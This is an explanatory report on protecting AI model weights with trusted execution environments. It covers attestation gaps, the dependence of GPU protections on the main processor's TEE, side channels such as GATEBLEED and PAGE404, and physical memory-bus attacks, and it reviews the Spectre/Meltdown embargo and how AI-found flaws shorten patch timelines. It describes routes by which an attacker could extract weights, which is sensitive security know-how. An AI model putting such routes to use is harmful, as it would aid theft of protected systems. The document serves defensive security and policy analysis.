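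Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that this works because an attestation identifies the code and the type of chip but not where the machine is. They propose adding a second signature from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified, which ties the TEE to a known data centre, and they built a version on Google Cloud. The developer then has to trust the provider to prevent physical tampering. That seems reasonable when the provider is a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but less so if a state has recruited one of its technicians.

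A stricter option is to send keys only to listed processors in secure locations. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless. This suits a developer that runs its own data centres, because it knows which processors it owns.

### Weights on a GPU still depend on the main processor

Flaws in the main processor can matter for the security of weights, even though frontier models do most of their computation on accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the main processor. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

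Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common way of connecting the two chips. The processor's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the processor's TEE could read the weights on the way, or steal the key that protects the connection. If the GPU accepts instructions from that TEE, the attacker might also be able to make the GPU send the weights back. All of this could happen while the GPU's own hardware is working as designed, so a developer should not count the two TEEs as independent layers.

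An alternative is to send the weights through the processor encrypted and decrypt them only inside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that work this way and control access to their own memory. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which developers don't have to trust the processor. They warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies need to approach chip makers early. Even with these features, an attacker might get data out by combining several permitted operations, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

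Accelerators also have side channels. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied the unit for AI arithmetic that Intel builds into some server processors. The chip powers the unit down when it is idle, and waking it takes up to 20,000 clock cycles. A program on the same core can time its own use of the unit to infer whether another program used it recently. The researchers used this timing to determine, with 81% accuracy, whether a given input had been in a language model's training data. In a model that sends each input to one of several specialised parts, they identified which part received the input with 100% accuracy.

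These results reveal facts about a model but not its weights. Kalyanapu and colleagues also used the unit to transmit data from a Spectre attack, at 0.067 bits per second. At that rate, transmitting a 256-bit key would take a little over an hour, and a terabyte of weights would take nearly four million years. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants.

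*PAGE404* (2026) found a related problem in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. An attacker in one partition of a shared GPU could identify the architecture of a language model running in another. RAND notes that a thief needs a model's architecture as well as its weights to run it, but thinks the architecture is much easier to steal in other ways. A developer that does not share its GPUs avoids this attack.

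### Whether the TEE is one layer or the whole boundary

Defenders of TEEs compare them with ordinary servers, where the hypervisor can read everything in a VM, so anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy the weights directly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) argues that a TEE replaces trust in the provider's software and administrators with trust mainly in the chip maker. The three writers, who work at the company Confidential.ai, concede that side channels remain and that trust is now concentrated in one company. They argue that attacks like TEE.fail confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model, and that whoever houses the machines is responsible for preventing them.

 

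TEEs also help against some Spectre attacks. Kaspersky reports that the researchers behind VMScape confirmed that AMD's memory encryption for VMs gives additional protection against it. Vendors patch flaws once they know about them, but customers may wait months for the fixes. According to The Hacker News, AMD listed fixes for two SEV-SNP flaws, Mior and Skyfall, on 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the full firmware only in November and December.

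The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to accept. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what TEEs are supposed to guard against. Whether he is right depends on where the machine is. In a developer's guarded building, a thief would have to get past the guards and open a server before attaching anything to its memory. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest using TEEs to place models with local service providers or on customers' premises without sharing the weights. There, the person with physical access may be the one the developer is trying to keep out, and could easily afford the $1,000 of second-hand equipment needed for an attack.

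Current commercial TEEs are not enough for SL4 under RAND's conditions. Their memory encryption protects against some physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading them, but Intel and AMD explicitly exclude attacks that use devices on the memory bus.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what else protects the weights if the TEE fails. If a developer keeps its model on dedicated machines, limits what can leave them and gives keys only to processors it owns, an attacker who breaks the TEE removes only one layer of protection. The TEE is still useful there because it would stop an ordinary dishonest administrator. A developer that sends its weights to someone else's facility and relies on the TEE to keep them secret has no other layer, and the attacks since 2018 give little reason to expect the TEE to withstand an attack by a state.

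## The coordinated disclosure, and who was left out

Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for seven months after researchers reported them. During that time, a group of companies prepared fixes under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Everyone outside the group kept using vulnerable processors without knowing about the flaws.

### From June 2017 to January 2018

Researchers at Google, several universities and private companies found the flaws independently, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) notes that experts had already discussed security issues of this kind in 1995. Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies disclose flaws safely.

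On 1 June 2017 the researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. Google's Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been 30 August. Intel (2018) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter that Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies, because they needed time to coordinate. Most of the fixes combined processor updates with changes to operating systems and virtualisation software, so no chip maker could complete them alone.

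Arm told some customers within ten days, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*. Other companies waited much longer. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, citing staff from Google, Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat, reports that Google's incident response team learned of the flaws 45 days late because the chip makers wrongly assumed Project Zero had told it.

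| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Researchers notify Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-June | Some of Arm's customers know |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team finds out |
| Late October | Work on web browsers begins, after Microsoft develops an attack on them |
| Early November | Chip makers, researchers and a few other companies meet in person |
| End of November | Red Hat receives official notice |
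| 3 January 2018 | The public finds out, six days ahead of schedule |

Work on the fixes helped expose the flaws before the companies announced them. Information began to appear in public in November 2017, and some experts worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws. The Register, a British technology news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large. Eric Doerr of Microsoft was surprised that it lasted as long as it did, since thousands of people were working on the fixes.

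### Inside and outside the embargo

Project Zero set the disclosure date, but the chip makers decided whom to tell beforehand. Matt Linton of Google's response team said Google's own criteria for early notice covered people who maintained operating systems or virtualisation software, designed chips, or wrote certain kernel drivers. An AI developer that only ran its models on affected servers would not have qualified.

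The large cloud providers qualified for early disclosure, and soon after the leak Microsoft, Google and Amazon could say that their cloud customers were largely protected. Smaller providers could not, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, complained that others "had a six-month head start". DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on one.

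The US government was also left out. Its computer emergency response team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws on 3 January, when the public did, as did CERT/CC. The White House's top cybersecurity official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had not known either.

Two Chinese companies, the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba, did know about the flaws before the public disclosure. The Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that the telecoms company Huawei had also found out early, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security company, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew about Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because the authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared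 the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a nondisclosure agreement covered what Intel had told it. Researchers found no evidence of misuse.

### Whether so much secrecy was justified

Intel said in its defence that it had told only companies that could help. It mainly sells components, so it needed computer makers and cloud providers to test and install the fixes. Intel argued that telling anyone else would have increased the risk of a leak without producing fixes any sooner. It had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws, and it had planned to brief governments before 9 January. A spokeswoman said the company had followed guidelines that US-CERT supported, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*.

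At a Senate committee hearing on 11 July 2018, which Intel declined to attend, senators questioned why foreign companies had known about the vulnerabilities before the US government. John Thune, the committee's chairman, told reporters that the delays and omissions were "a big mistake". Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly. Thune preferred a voluntary solution, and Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk* described legislation on disclosure as "far from imminent".

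Manion's criticism was milder and more useful. He considered the process "reasonably successful" because competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought seven months was probably too long to keep the government uninformed. Intel had listed CERT/CC's own disclosure guide among the practices it followed, and Manion replied that existing guidance already allowed companies to tell governments sooner.

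Manion wanted companies to notify more vendors and, in serious cases, the organisations that run critical infrastructure or install updates for large numbers of users. CERT/CC usually informs a wider group than the chip makers did and accepts that this occasionally causes a leak. Manion argued that flaws affecting many companies need shorter embargoes, because each extra participant raises the risk of a leak. He doubted that one global coordinator could handle every case and suggested a more formal network of coordinators instead.

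Deciding which governments to tell is harder. Companies sell to many countries and may not want to favour one. They also have to trust each government not to use the flaw for spying. A Microsoft programme gives qualified governments five days' notice, but this leak came six days early, so even that notice would have come too late.

Late notice also made the patches riskier. One early Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Server 2008 accidentally let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer, which was arguably worse than Meltdown. Other updates stopped some AMD machines from starting or made Intel machines unstable. Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, warned CERT/CC in a letter that late notice adds to the risk for companies that must test patches extensively (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and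 Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

### What an undisclosed flaw means for weights

A developer outside the embargo could not have patched its servers before January 2018, however quickly it normally installed updates. It would have faced little risk during the seven-month embargo if it used dedicated machines. If it shared servers with a small provider's other customers, it would have been exposed throughout the embargo and for weeks afterwards.

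RAND lists "direct access to zero-days at scale" as one way to steal model weights. A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to the vendor or the wider security community, so no patch exists. RAND scores the feasibility of this route at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for criminal groups and insiders (OC3), and 4 and 5 for the two classes of state operation (OC4 and OC5). An embargoed flaw is just as useful against an organisation that has no patch, though it isn't strictly a zero-day because the vendor knows about it. A state that can monitor the companies inside an embargo may therefore learn of flaws without having to discover them.

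Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that supply network products in China to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days. A Chinese computer maker that received an embargoed warning today might have to break either its nondisclosure agreement or the law. Chip makers could leave such companies out, but then those companies' customers would get patches late.

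RAND wants the developer's security team at SL4 to be able to discover zero-days itself, in addition to the independent layers of protection meant for attackers of this kind. This would help with software flaws, but finding a hardware flaw like Meltdown would take unusual expertise.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Large cloud providers still tend to be protected first. Google had protected its own systems against the AMD Turin flaws before it warned customers in November 2026. The processor updates had been in Linux's public firmware collection since 23 September, about seven weeks earlier. But The Hacker News reported on 12 November that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

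In 2017, the chip makers had no obvious reason to consider warning AI companies about Spectre and Meltdown. AI developers now sometimes get direct warnings, as they did about TDXRay before its publication.

A flaw in server firmware shows how long the later stages can take. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use in the software that starts a computer. A bug in its network-boot code let an attacker on the network take over a machine before the operating system loaded. Google's researchers used the bug to get past Secure Boot, a check meant to block unsigned software. A data centre that sets up its servers over the network could be vulnerable, even though the bug is not in the processor.

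According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), a review system built on Google's Gemini models found the bug in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it again in early September from the source code alone. Developers merged the fix on 15 October and published an advisory on 22 October. The server maker HPE's fixed versions date from 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), so its customers had to wait about three weeks after the advisory for a fix. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach all affected machines.

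The second discovery came about four months after the first, while the flaw was still secret. An embargo works only if nobody hostile finds the flaw in the meantime, and AI makes it more likely that someone will. Processor flaws may be somewhat different, because chip makers do not publish their designs as EDK II's developers publish their code. A model would have to run experiments on real chips, as Horn did. Nothing obvious prevents this, but it is a different task from reading source code.

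### Less time to patch

AI has already greatly increased the number of patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, said companies install emergency patches in core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing.

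That haste can also cause failures. After an internal NSA network went down on 17 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports this alongside outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from a cyberattack, and nobody has connected them to processor flaws. The NSA case still shows that even a security agency can struggle to patch quickly without breaking something.

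Waiting to patch has become more dangerous too. Google has reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Inferring a processor flaw from unusual patches took experts in 2017, and such work is now easier. Only 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 are known to have been exploited, so most companies can safely give many patches low priority. Developers of frontier models should rely less on that figure, because a state that used a flaw to steal weights would try to keep the theft secret.

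These pressures are shortening embargoes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual 90-day embargo to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) that the change takes effect in 2027 and responds to the greater chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Thirty days after the first notice of Spectre and Meltdown, Google's own response team had not yet heard of them. Anthropic will negotiate longer schedules for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to technical specifications, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), so a similar processor flaw might get more time.

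Fixing flaws remains slower than finding them. Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by late November 2026 but had confirmed patches for only 629, about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the others may have patches that Anthropic has not confirmed. Even so, a state that stole Anthropic's list would gain many flaws to use against other companies, including other AI developers.
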